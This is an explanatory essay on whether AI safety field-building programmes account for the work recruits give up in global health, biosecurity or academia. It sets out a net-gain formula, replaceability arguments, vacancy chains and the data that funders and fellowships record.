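# Talent drawn from other causes and academia as a cost of AI safety field-building

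## What is the worry about AI safety taking people from other work?

AI safety is the attempt to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, through technical research, policy work and the organisations that support both. Over the past decade, philanthropic funders have paid to expand it through field-building, which many of them call capacity-building. This means increasing the number or skill of people in a field through fellowships, courses, events and career advice. Some of the people these programmes bring in would otherwise have worked in global health, biosecurity, academic machine learning or government. The work they would have done there counts against the benefits of field-building, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any programme's budget.

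*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) urged more people to make a career of field-building. Asya Bergal works on the capacity-building team of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. A commenter asked whether the case took account of opportunity cost, meaning the value of what people would be doing if they were not working on AI. The commenter could not see why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless, or with a background in public health, should switch, and reported having met dozens of such people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests.

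The commenter who answered in the thread conceded part of this. They wrote that AI safety needs many kinds of people besides researchers, and that field-builders now put a lot of effort into finding policy researchers, operations staff, managers, recruiters and communications people. They accepted that a move would still make no sense for some applicants. Kairos, an organisation that runs a research mentorship programme and supports university AI safety groups, had tried to word its decision emails to nudge people whose strengths might lie elsewhere towards other options, while encouraging those who might read too much into a rejection. But the commenter also thought that very capable people often stay out of AI safety because of impostor syndrome, and knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. They concluded that not everyone should drop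 what they are doing for this emergency, but that "a lot of people should".

The two doctors are some evidence that experience in public health carries over to AI, but they don't show what public health lost when they left, which is what the reader had asked about. The appeal to an emergency is relevant, since a large enough and near enough danger would justify almost any loss elsewhere, but the commenter didn't estimate the size of either the danger or the loss. The commenter also didn't say whether anyone who funds this work factors the loss in, which was the original question. The reader's own evidence is thin too, since "dozens of people" who "seem pressured" is one person's impression, and we don't know how many of them moved.

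### Who pays, and how large the field is

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. Bergal reports that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025 with a staff of 11, about a third of the people who make AI grants there. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion that year across all causes, so this team accounted for roughly a seventh of the total. The team works on global catastrophic risks in general, and Bergal describes its focus as mostly AI these days, so some of the $150 million probably went to work outside AI.

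Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Bergal sorts the programmes that tend to change careers into content, such as books, blogs and videos; university and city groups, where students meet others who are considering the same career; training programmes; and conferences, workshops and retreats. The training programmes include MATS, which places fellows with research mentors, BlueDot Impact's online courses, and the Tarbell Fellowship, which prepares journalists to cover AI. Bergal also mentions career advice and shared offices such as Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

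The cost depends on the audience. Undergraduates at a retreat have not yet started a career, so most of what they give up lies in the future and is hard to know. Bergal's list of things worth funding now also includes programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area and introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics. These people already have jobs, often with many years of training behind them. Some of the workshops may only aim to inform, though, and a policymaker who learns about AI and then returns to the ministry has not given up their existing work.

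80,000 Hours says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a more detailed count, organisation by organisation, of about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, with roughly 600 of the 2025 total in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. A reader objected that the count left out dozens of organisations, and the writer agreed to add the ones the reader had named.

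The true figure could be a good deal higher. 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. BlueDot's figure probably covers a wider range of jobs than the estimate of 1,100 people in the field, since otherwise nearly everyone in AI safety would have taken a BlueDot course. Any estimate of how many people AI safety has taken from other work is uncertain for the same reason, because it depends on which jobs count as AI safety.

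AI safety training programmes take in more people each year than the field employs. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that around 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows will go through AI safety fellowships in 2026, twice the size of the whole field in the detailed count a year earlier. Most of them cannot have left a career for good. SPAR, the mentorship programme that Kairos runs, is remote and part-time, so participants can keep a job or finish a degree. Agustin Covarrubias, the co-director of Kairos, expected it to take about 500 people in its autumn 2026 round alone, some of them on biosecurity projects. Counting fellows would greatly overstate the loss to other fields. The growth in full-time posts is a better guide, and the detailed count puts it at about 700 over three years. One large health ministry employs far more people than that. Any harm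 to global health would therefore come from losing particular people, though the number who left could also matter in a much smaller field such as biosecurity.

### Money, staff time and the work given up

Discussions of the cost of field-building tend not to distinguish between money, the time of the people who run the programmes, and the work newcomers would otherwise have done elsewhere.

Money is the easiest resource to measure and perhaps the least scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would usually go unspent without that hire. The post is a job advertisement, so it may exaggerate the job's importance. But a commenter on Bergal's post similarly predicted that gifts from donors connected with the AI company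 Anthropic would soon make good people and good projects the limit on AI safety work. If that is right, a programme's budget becomes a poor measure of what it takes from other work, which is mostly people's working time.

Field-builders themselves give a fair amount of attention to staff time. The people who run a fellowship could be doing research or policy work instead, and Bergal asks whether they should. Bergal thinks many recent hires at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, would do more good by founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, was more guarded when Bergal put this to him. He did not know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. Bergal admits to having no rigorous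 way to compare the two kinds of work, and the comparison is only between kinds of work within AI safety.

The argument for AI safety field-building tends to leave out the work that recruits give up. In the multiplier argument, as Bergal sets it out, you can spend a little time on direct work yourself, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles your lifetime impact, because a whole extra career goes to the problem. Bergal says this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people as talented as you are, and offers evidence for the second, including a survey of people in the field about what had shaped their careers. Neither premise covers what the friend would otherwise have done. The estimate is right only if that would have been of little value.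 If the friend would have done public health work half as valuable as their AI safety work, the world gains half as much as the argument implies.

For some recruits, that omission matters little. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance by default and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. Few people would consider the lost trading a serious loss, though a trader who gave most of the salary to malaria charities would be a different case. Losing a decade spent feeding the homeless, the reader's example, would be much more serious, but the multiplier argument treats the two alike.

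80,000 Hours acknowledges this worry. In its example of a field-builder who helps ten people into AI safety jobs, it notes in brackets that the result depends on "what they would have done without you". The first item on its list of ways field-building can backfire is encouraging people to work on something "less impactful than their other options". It says it has seen such outcomes but believes they are significantly rarer than good ones. Its reasons include that field-building mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers rather than forcing them down a path, and that people tend to notice when advice does not suit them.

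That belief isn't based on any count, and the second reason covers only part of the problem. A doctor who moves into AI policy will probably notice if they are bad at it, but if they are good at it, they have no particular reason to find out how the clinic they left is doing.

Much of the same comment thread was about a separate worry: some readers feared that field-building leads people into AI capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful and so might bring the danger closer. A commenter from MATS replied that its alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by eight to one. That ratio concerns how much good recruits do after moving, but the hospital or laboratory they left loses them either way.

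### Terms, and an invented case

A cause area is one of the problems that donors and workers choose between, such as global health, biosecurity or AI safety. A recruit is anyone who moves into AI safety, whether or not a programme caused the move. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. The displaced career is the work a recruit would have done if they had not moved.

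The career displaced by AI safety is the one the recruit would otherwise have had, which is often not their last job. Suppose a malaria researcher had already decided to resign and join a consultancy when an AI safety fellowship offer arrived. The displaced career is consultancy, because malaria research would have lost the researcher anyway. A student may have no last job, so the displaced career could be any of several they might have gone on to.

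Many recruits would have moved into AI safety without any help, so a programme is responsible for only some of the moves. For BlueDot, 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, which it treats as equivalent to being responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is only illustrative, but the correct figure should apply to the losses too. A programme that claims credit for 100 careers in AI safety has also taken 100 careers from other work.

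Two imaginary fellowships each spend $1 million, occupy four staff for a year and place ten people in full-time AI safety jobs. None of these people would have moved without the fellowship. The first recruits final-year computer science students who were about to join software companies. Those companies had hundreds of applicants for each post and hire the next person on the list. The second recruits epidemiologists with ten years' experience in national malaria programmes. Each of their posts stands empty for six months, and then the replacement works at half the epidemiologist's level for two years before catching up. That is a loss of a year and a half of experienced work per post, or fifteen years across all ten.

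Both fellowships can report ten recruits at $100,000 each. The second may still be the better use of the money if epidemiologists can do things in AI safety that new graduates cannot, such as judging whether an AI system would help someone start an epidemic. But their advantage would have to be large enough to make up for fifteen years of malaria control, and a funder who sees only the number of recruits and the budget cannot tell whether it is.

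## How would one calculate what a recruit's old career was worth?

To choose between the two invented fellowships, a funder needs to estimate what each move gains and loses in a unit that applies to both fields, such as years of healthy life or the dollars a donor would give for the work. People disagree widely about how many of these units a year of malaria control or AI safety research is worth, but the arithmetic is the same whichever values they choose.

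### The formula

Suppose a recruit does work worth 14 units in an AI safety job, and the person who would otherwise have got the job would have produced 4. AI safety gains 10 units (N). The recruit's old work was worth 12 units, and the backfill (the person who takes over the old post) produces 4, so the old field loses 8 units (O). The world gains N − O, or 2 units, from the move.

The programme deserves credit for this only if it caused the move. Attribution, or a, is the probability that the recruit would have stayed put without the programme. If a is 0.3, there is a 70% chance that the recruit would have moved anyway. As with BlueDot's courses, the same figure applies to the gain and the loss:

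net gain = a × (N − O)

In this example the programme's net gain is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 units. A programme that reports only a × N will claim 3 units, five times its net gain. A critic who subtracts all of O from that figure will get 3 − 8 = −5, and will blame the programme for losses that would have happened without it.

Suppose two programmes each have ten recruits, with a = 0.3 and N = 10 for everyone. The first recruits people whose old fields lose little when they leave, so O = 0.5 and its net gain is 10 × 0.3 × 9.5 = 28.5 units. The second recruits people who were doing valuable work that few others could do, so O = 8 and its net gain is 10 × 0.3 × 2 = 6 units. Both programmes can claim to have caused three career changes, but if each cost $1 million, the first produced a unit of good for about $35,000 and the second for about $167,000.

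Averages can mislead because the people a programme influences most may not be typical of its recruits. Suppose one recruit was already leaving a dull job for AI safety (a = 0.1, O = 1), and another was happily running a vaccine trial until the programme changed their mind (a = 0.5, O = 8). With N = 10 for both, the total net gain is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 units. Using the average a of 0.3 and the average O of 4.5 for both recruits gives a total of 3.3. This is too high because the programme had more influence on the recruit who gave up the more valuable work.

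Attribution also goes wrong when several programmes share a recruit. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* explains that Bergal's team asked people to list the four most important influences on their careers, and some people might not have moved without all four. If those influences were four programmes, each could truthfully set a = 1, but a funder who added up their results would count both the recruit's new career and the loss to the old field four times. A funder who pays for all four should estimate one value of a for the whole set.

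Some programmes only bring a move forward. If the recruit would have moved two years later anyway, the programme gets credit for two years of N and is responsible for the loss of two years of O.

### Subtracting 1/k

80,000 Hours has accounted for the old career by taking a percentage off the estimated value of the new one. In a discussion of its annual review, a reader called Jan asked what counterfactual lay behind the high values it had put on some career changes. 80,000 Hours replied that it considered what the person would otherwise have done, and whether others in the community would have brought about a similar change soon afterwards. But it thought the person's next best option mattered less than one might expect, because a few careers do far more good than most. It reasoned that someone who switches to a better option might double their impact or multiply it by ten, so the estimate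 needs to come down by only 10% to 50%.

To derive the rule, let k be the number by which the move multiplies the person's impact, so that k = N/O. Then O = N/k, and

N − O = N × (1 − 1/k)

The deduction for the old career is therefore 1/k of the gain. Here is the result for several values of k when N = 10:

| k | O | Share of N to deduct | N − O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 5% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 9 |
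| 2 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 80% | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 200% | −10 |

When k = 1, the lost career was worth as much as the whole gain from the move. If k is lower, the move does net harm, and a programme that causes more such moves does more harm.

The algebra is right, but you need to know O to work out k, so the shortcut still requires valuing the old career. 80,000 Hours offered 2 and 10 as multipliers that someone "might well" achieve, but gave no data on how often people do. It called the resulting deduction small next to the other uncertainties in its estimates. That is reasonable at k = 10 but harder to accept at k = 2, where the deduction is half the value, and the reply didn't consider lower multipliers. Fat tails don't settle the matter either, because some recruits may already have had one of the few jobs that do far more good than the rest.

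When k is uncertain, the expected deduction is larger than the deduction calculated from the average k. Suppose a funder thinks a recruit's k is equally likely to be 10 or 1. The average k is 5.5, which gives a deduction of 18%. But the deduction is equally likely to be 10% or 100%, so the expected deduction is 55%. A modest chance that the old career was just as valuable can raise the expected deduction a lot, and a calculation using a typical or average k would miss this.

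You also have to account for replacement in both fields when calculating k. Suppose a recruit produces 10 units in an AI safety job where the runner-up would have produced 9, and used to produce 5 units in a job where the backfill produces 4. The recruit's output has doubled, but N (10 − 9) and O (5 − 4) are both 1, so k = 1 and the world is no better off.

### Can someone else do the old job?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done a job nearly as well. It became a central idea in career advice through an argument about whether to join a charity. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) imagined Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two-thirds of it. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor, and the person hired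 in her place would save nine, taking the job saves only one extra life. Few high earners give much to charity, so nobody would replace her donations.

The argument works in reverse for people who leave. If Sophie takes the charity job and later moves to AI safety, one fewer life is saved each week, provided the charity can still hire the person who would have saved nine. But MacAskill chose the figure of nine for illustration. When he estimated the overall advantage of earning and giving, he assumed that half of the benefit of the charity job would have happened anyway. On that assumption, Sophie's departure means five fewer lives saved each week, so O is five times as large. He also noted that replacement could be considerably more complicated than he described. He left the complications aside because they didn't affect his philosophical point, but they do affect any estimate of O.

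80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, made a bolder claim in its early years. *Just what is making a difference*, which it now marks as out of date, argued that conventionally ethical careers are so competitive that whoever takes your place will be almost as good as you. Unless you have special talents, it concluded, taking the job makes "almost zero" difference. If that were true, O would be close to zero for most recruits from charities and hospitals, and there would be no need to worry about their old fields. N would also be close to zero for most recruits to competitive AI safety jobs.

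80,000 Hours then withdrew the claim and apologised for it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) still held that workers make less difference than their visible results suggest, but added that nobody knows how much less, and that half of a large impact is still large. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the second best, as employers often say. The person who would have taken the job is also free to do something else useful. 80,000 Hours worried that its earlier view had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

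Those reasons apply to departures as well as arrivals. An employer who struggled to fill a post once will probably struggle again when the recruit leaves. If the recruit was the best candidate by a wide margin, the replacement will be worse by about the same margin. 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. A field-builder could similarly ask a recruit's old employer how long the post stayed empty and how good the new person is.

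Jan thought 80,000 Hours had overcorrected. It had gone from calling a worker's counterfactual impact negligible to calling it very uncertain, and Jan wrote that this uncertainty was no reason to remove replaceability from the model completely. He had what he called a vague impression that the central organisations in effective altruism (the movement to do as much good as possible with money and careers) usually had good candidates to choose from. So the impact of sending someone to one of them should be that person's advantage over the next-best candidate. 80,000 Hours answered that these organisations were short of talent, and cited a 2017 survey in which the organisations placed a high value on extra staff even after allowing for replacement.

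Neither side had good evidence. Employers know their own hiring rounds but have an interest in saying they need more people, and Jan was relying on an impression. The disagreement matters for AI safety because a strong runner-up reduces N. If the recruit would produce 10 units and the runner-up 8, N is only 2, so displacing a career worth 3 units after backfill makes the move a net loss.

N also depends on what the runner-up does next. Suppose they fill a post at another AI safety organisation that would otherwise have stood empty, and produce 6 units there. Without the recruit, the field would have had the runner-up's 8 units. With the recruit, it has 10 + 6 = 16, so N is 8. If the runner-up goes into advertising instead, N is 2. So Jan could be right that there are good runners-up, and 80,000 Hours could still be right that an extra recruit is valuable, if the rejected candidates find other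 work in the field.

### How many jobs does a departure remove?

Economists can study replacement by asking how many jobs are created when one more person joins a field, which is the subject of 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). The same reasoning can show how many jobs disappear when someone leaves.

Start with an ordinary labour market, with many employers and many workers of similar skill. When a worker leaves, employers compete for the ones who remain and the wage rises very slightly. The higher wage attracts some people from elsewhere, and it also leads employers to cut some posts. Let s be the number of workers who would come in for each unit by which the wage rises, and d the number of posts employers would cut. The wage stops rising when the newcomers and the cuts together make up for the missing worker. At that point the share of a job that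 has disappeared is

d / (s + d)

If workers and employers are equally responsive to wages, half a job disappears per departure. If workers are three times as responsive as employers, a quarter of a job disappears. These are averages over many departures, and most single departures don't change wages at all.

80,000 Hours suggested rough values for how many jobs one more entrant adds in different kinds of work. The figure is close to zero where a government or professional body fixes the number of places, as with medical school. It is less than a half in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to and from other industries. It may be between a half and one in charities, because people who badly want to do charity work don't leave when pay falls a little. It is close to one in very specialised jobs, where an employer takes everyone who is good enough and still can't find enough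 people. These are guesses from theory, since there are hardly any usable estimates for single industries.

The loss also depends on when a person leaves. If a student turns down a place at medical school to take an AI safety course, medicine loses almost nothing, since another applicant takes the place. A doctor who leaves after qualifying has already used a training place that nobody else can now take, and 80,000 Hours treated the market for qualified doctors in Britain as much closer to an ordinary labour market. The same programme could therefore have an O near zero when it recruits an applicant to medical school and a large O when it recruits a thirty-year-old doctor.

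Hiring everyone above a standard is called threshold hiring. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gave the trading firm Jane Street as an example. Hiring one person didn't lead the firm to reject another, because it was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. If AI safety organisations hire this way, N is nearly the full value of a recruit's work there, and if a small biosecurity laboratory does, O is nearly the full value of the work the recruit did at the laboratory.

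Paul Christiano, another early writer on career choice, replied to Kuhn that the threshold depends on how crowded the sector is. Employers raise their standards as people join and lower them as people leave, so the long-run effect should be closer to what it would be in an ordinary market. In the same discussion, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that one entrant adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs.

That range leaves O very uncertain. Suppose a recruit's old work was worth 10 units a year and a successor would produce 8. If the departure removes 0.2 of a job, the field loses 0.2 × 10 for the missing work plus 0.8 × 2 for the successor's lower output, a total of 3.6 units. If the departure removes 0.8 of a job, the loss is 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 units. Both figures would be lower if the employer could cut something less important than the recruit's work. Even a funder who knew the successor's output exactly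 wouldn't know whether the loss was nearer a third of the recruit's work or most of it.

Todd also argued that most fields have diminishing returns, so that the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth. This tends to favour moves into AI safety, which employs perhaps a thousand or two people. If each doubling of a field's workforce does the same amount of good, one extra worker in a field of n people is worth an amount proportional to 1/n. Someone who moves from a field of 100,000 to an equally important field of 1,000 multiplies their impact by 100, before any allowance for skills or replacement. Someone who moves between two equally important fields of 1,000 people gains nothing. The assumption is crude, but it shows why a small field can lose a great deal from a few departures even if it isn't more important than a large one.

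### Following the vacancies

Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), distinguishes two ways to analyze replacement. The Simple Analysis compares you only with the person who takes your place. The Sophisticated Analysis follows the whole chain, since that person usually leaves a job of their own, which somebody else fills, and so on.

In an invented example, a malaria programme has three posts. Amina runs it and produces 10 units a year, Ben is the deputy and produces 7, and Chipo is an analyst who produces 5. Amina leaves for AI safety. Ben takes over as director and produces 8 units there, Chipo becomes deputy and produces 6, and the programme hires Daniel, a new graduate, who produces 3 as the analyst. If you compare Amina with Ben as director, the loss is 2 units a year. But the programme's total output has fallen from 22 units to 17, a loss of 5, because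 it also lost 1 unit at the deputy's post and 2 at the analyst's.

Where the chain ends matters more than any single step. If the programme can't find an analyst, it loses the full value of the third post and the total rises to 8 units. If Daniel would otherwise have sold insurance, the total stays at 5. If he would have been a nurse in a district hospital, the hospital's loss also belongs in O, even though it never employed Amina.

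Delays in filling posts add up. In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk (2012) described a surgeon who performs about 4,000 life-saving operations if she works from 25 to 70. If she retires at 47 instead, the other surgeons work somewhat more while the hospital hires a replacement, and they and the new surgeon save the 2,000 people she would have saved. This fits a hospital where colleagues can cover. In the malaria programme, if each of the three posts stood empty for four months with nobody to cover, the programme would lose a year of work in total, on top of the lower output afterwards.

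Longer chains are harder to follow, and no field-building programme could trace every vacancy it causes. But a programme could follow the first two or three vacancies for a sample of recruits, which would at least show whether chains tend to end with somebody new entering the field or with an empty post.

### Able people are valuable in both fields

Field-building programmes look for talented, hard-working people who care about helping others. These people were probably good at their old jobs, so O rises with N. A programme that estimates N from the achievements of its best recruits and O from the output of an average worker will exaggerate the net gain. Suppose a strong recruit has an N of 10, and the old field would lose 1 if an average employee left. The programme deducts 10% from N. But if the recruit was five times as good as the average employee, O is 5 and the programme should deduct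 50%.

The two doctors mentioned in the replies to Bergal's post have done exceptional work on AI risk, which is some evidence that they would also have done exceptional work in public health. 80,000 Hours has said that people with a good personal fit for a job probably aren't especially replaceable in it, and that would apply to both of the doctors' jobs.

How closely O follows N depends on which skills the recruit uses. A talent for managing people is useful almost anywhere, so a good manager will have a high N and a high O. Twenty years of experience with mosquito-borne disease may be worth a great deal in public health and little in AI safety. An excellent scientist with that background could be a poor recruit, and a programme that selects for general excellence may recruit them anyway.

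If AI safety uses a person's abilities twice as well as their old field does, k is 2 for both an average recruit and a brilliant one, though the brilliant one's move produces a larger net gain. A recruit's talent is therefore not evidence that k is high.

### Moves that don't last

So far N and O have covered a whole career, but many people try AI safety for a while and leave. For them you would add up N and O over the years away, plus any lasting change when they return. Suppose someone produces 4 units a year for AI safety over three years, while their old field loses 2 units a year. After returning, they produce 1 unit a year less than they otherwise would have for two years while they catch up. The net gain is 12 − 6 − 2 = 4 units. If they came back with useful new skills, the last term would be positive.

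A short absence can be worse per year for the old field than a permanent one. Employers rarely hire a replacement for somebody who will be away for six months, so the work may stop. They usually advertise the post after a permanent departure, but then the recruit can't have it back and may be able to return only at a lower level, or not at all.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed insurance for people who try to start a field-building project and fail. It would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected the funder to pay out little, because most people worth encouraging are wrong to think they couldn't go back. But the commenter mainly had in mind people who already worked in AI safety or effective altruism, who would be returning to a field that knows them and values what they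 tried. The insurance would also protect the person's income without helping the employer they left. O depends on whether a returning epidemiologist gets back to work of the same value.

### Does an emergency make the old career matter less?

The commenter who called AI an emergency was making a claim about N in the formula. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe soon, work that reduces the danger is worth more. The people who relied on the recruit's old work still need it as much as before, so O doesn't change.

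A large enough increase in N makes any fixed O small by comparison. If N rises from 10 to 100 while O stays at 8, the deduction falls from 80% to 8%. But this works only for people who can help. Someone who has spent ten years feeding the homeless might have an O of 3 and, with no particular aptitude for anything AI safety needs, an N of 0.1. An emergency that makes all AI safety work ten times as valuable would raise their N only to 1, so moving would still do harm. The emergency argument therefore supports the commenter's conclusion that not everyone should move, but it doesn't show who should, so a programme would still have to estimate N and O for the people it recruits.

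Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, proposed that how much to give up in an emergency depends on how soon it will reach its critical point and how well you know what to do about it. Skipping sleep may make sense if you have five hours, but not if you have a year. Working exhausting hours to pay the mortgage makes sense if you know that you will otherwise lose your home. Where you don't know what would help, you should mostly keep your general abilities intact, since they are more likely to be useful than whatever you would gain by sacrificing them.

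Salamon thought that AI risk did poorly on the second test because people had inaccurate ideas about what to do about it. She wouldn't have been surprised if the period of greatest risk were a couple of years away or more than thirty, and she thought that many who were burning themselves out might contribute at least as well by building broad skills. She was writing about sleep, savings and hobbies rather than changing fields, and some of her views may be out of date since 2022, but the second test also applies to careers. N is roughly the size of the danger multiplied by the chance that the recruit's work reduces it. If the danger is five times as large as you thought, but that chance is a fifth of what you thought, N hasn't changed.

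The emergency could reduce O in one way. Some work pays off only in the distant future, and a catastrophe would prevent that. If you think there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe before a new malaria vaccine is ready, you should value the vaccine research about 10% less. You would need to be nearly certain of a catastrophe to treat the research as worthless, and even then meals and bed nets would help people this year.

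The emergency argument could also increase O if it persuades many people at once. A field can usually replace one epidemiologist by moving others up. If ten leave in the same year, the field runs out of qualified people sooner and more posts stay empty.

### Short timelines and automated research

Many people who call AI an emergency also expect AI systems to do most research within a few years. That expectation could raise or lower N. Work done shortly before a dangerous period may matter more than work done long before it, but a recruit who takes years to train may have little time left to do useful work.

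Bergal thinks the time recruits take to become useful is a problem mainly for programmes aimed at people as young as high-school students. She has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most field-building looks good to her even on very short timelines. But she is describing people her team knows about, and a funder probably hears most about the quickest learners.

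A commenter on Bergal's post was much more pessimistic. They expected AI systems to outperform the top human experts by 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would always lag behind the best systems in research ability. Mentors and collaborators would then have little reason to work with them. Others replied that newcomers don't need five years of research experience, especially when AI models can fill the gaps. The commenter agreed, but expected that people who managed AI agents without some minimum of background knowledge would soon lose that job to another agent.

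If the commenter's guess is right and the half who lag behind contribute nothing, the average N falls from 10 to 5. For the ten recruits with O = 0.5, the programme's net gain falls from 28.5 to 13.5 units. For the ten with O = 8, a net gain of 6 units becomes a net loss of 9.

Short timelines also make it more important that recruits can return to their old careers. Suppose someone takes a year to become useful and then adds 4 units a year to AI safety, while their old field loses 1 unit a year. Over thirty years the gain is 116 units and the loss is 30. If AI systems take over the recruit's work after three years, the gain is only 8 units. The loss is 3 units if the recruit can then return to the old job, but it is still 30 if they can't. To make up for a loss of 30, they would have to add 15 units in each of their two useful years. AI might also take over the old job, which would cut O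 short in the same way, but a nurse's work looks harder to automate than a research assistant's.

Another commenter on the post doubted that research was the right thing to measure, believing that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research and most of it by helping others understand what is happening and what might be done about it. The pessimistic commenter accepted that the worry about lagging behind AI applied much less to policy and communications. If they are right, short timelines reduce N less for a civil servant or public health doctor with years of experience than for a student hoping to become a junior researcher. But the civil servant and the doctor would also be the hardest for their old fields to replace.

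## What do funders and training programmes record about the careers recruits leave?

Funders and programmes have gathered a lot of evidence on attribution (a) and some on what AI safety gains from a move (N), but much less on what the old field loses (O). MATS has asked participants what they would otherwise have spent a winter doing. 80,000 Hours has sometimes deducted something for the careers its readers gave up, but it guessed the amounts. Its recent public figures are mostly counts of people who found jobs.

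### What influenced people to move

Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving ran similar surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising early-career people. The question about their four most important influences was open-ended, so they could name anything, including their partner or their own curiosity.

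In a 2023 survey of 329 people, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Eighty-two respondents named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours and 38 named the effective altruism conferences EAG and EAGx. Only six named MATS, which had started in winter 2021–22.

The survey is good evidence for Bergal's claim that deliberate efforts can change careers. It is weaker evidence on how often they do, because one of someone's top four influences may only have made the move happen sooner. One grantmaker Bergal quotes credited a career grant from Coefficient Giving and an AI governance fellowship with making them useful much sooner, but thought they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. The sample leaves out people who tried this work and went back to something else, so it can't show how often programmes drew people out of careers for work they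 didn't stay in.

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether the career moves did any good. If a programme gained more influence over people whose old careers were worth more than their new ones, it would score higher on a survey of influences.

Bergal's comparison of field-building with direct work on AI risk doesn't mention the careers that recruits leave, and neither does an appendix on the harm that field-building can do. According to the appendix, field-building can misrepresent important ideas to a broad audience, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the community worse. The appendix is short and Bergal says that harm wasn't the main subject, so the team may still consider recruits' old careers when it assesses a particular grant.

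### Whose time counts as a cost

In 2022, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* described the team's change from "cost-effectiveness" to "time-effectiveness". Longtermists, who give high priority to improving the far future, had far more money available than before, and their working hours had become scarcer. The team's commitments had risen from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021. For its newer programmes, such as scholarships, the team therefore began to ask how much good longtermist work a programme would produce per hour of its own time, and paid less attention to the amount per dollar.

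Zabel wrote that the team would ideally have a rate for converting longtermists' time into dollars, so that it could add time and money into one total cost. Suppose a scholarship costs $50,000 and ten hours of a grantmaker's time, and persuades a tuberculosis researcher to spend the next thirty years on AI safety. The total would include the $50,000 and the ten hours but not the thirty years, because the researcher was not a longtermist when the grant was made. Once the researcher has moved, an hour they spend mentoring a student does count as a cost.

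Zabel offered the measure as a rule of thumb for a grantmaker with too little time. It may work well enough for choosing between two programmes that recruit similar people, but it works badly if one recruits undergraduates and the other recruits doctors. The team was also collecting less of the information that would show this difference in recruits. It had begun to spend less time evaluating grants, and Zabel thought it had asked grantees for too much information for too long. Zabel worried that the team would favour projects with impressive numbers over those with benefits that are hard to measure, and losses that nobody records are even easier to neglect.

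MATS has paid closer attention to the time of its mentors, who are experienced AI safety researchers. Its retrospective on the Winter 2023–24 programme reported that 95% of mentors would have had less time for their own projects if they had taken on another participant. If they hadn't mentored, 74% would have spent their mentoring time on their existing projects. MATS gave this as a reason for setting a high bar for admission. When choosing mentors, it also asks how each one would spend their time without its support.

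That question is about O, and MATS could ask it about applicants too. But MATS says that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, so it chooses participants mostly to suit its mentors. Mentors can judge how useful an applicant would be in AI safety, but they have no particular reason to consider what the applicant's laboratory or employer would lose, and usually no way of finding out.

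80,000 Hours used to put a figure on its own staff's time, assuming that they could have earned to give (taken a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary). *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* (2016) estimated that each of them would have donated about £18,000 a year. They had worked 28 years between them, so the lost donations came to about £504,000, on top of the £700,000 the project had spent. 80,000 Hours rounded the total up to £1.5 million and noted that most estimates by similar organisations left out lost donations. For 2016 alone, 80,000 Hours (2016) put the total at £350,000 to £500,000.

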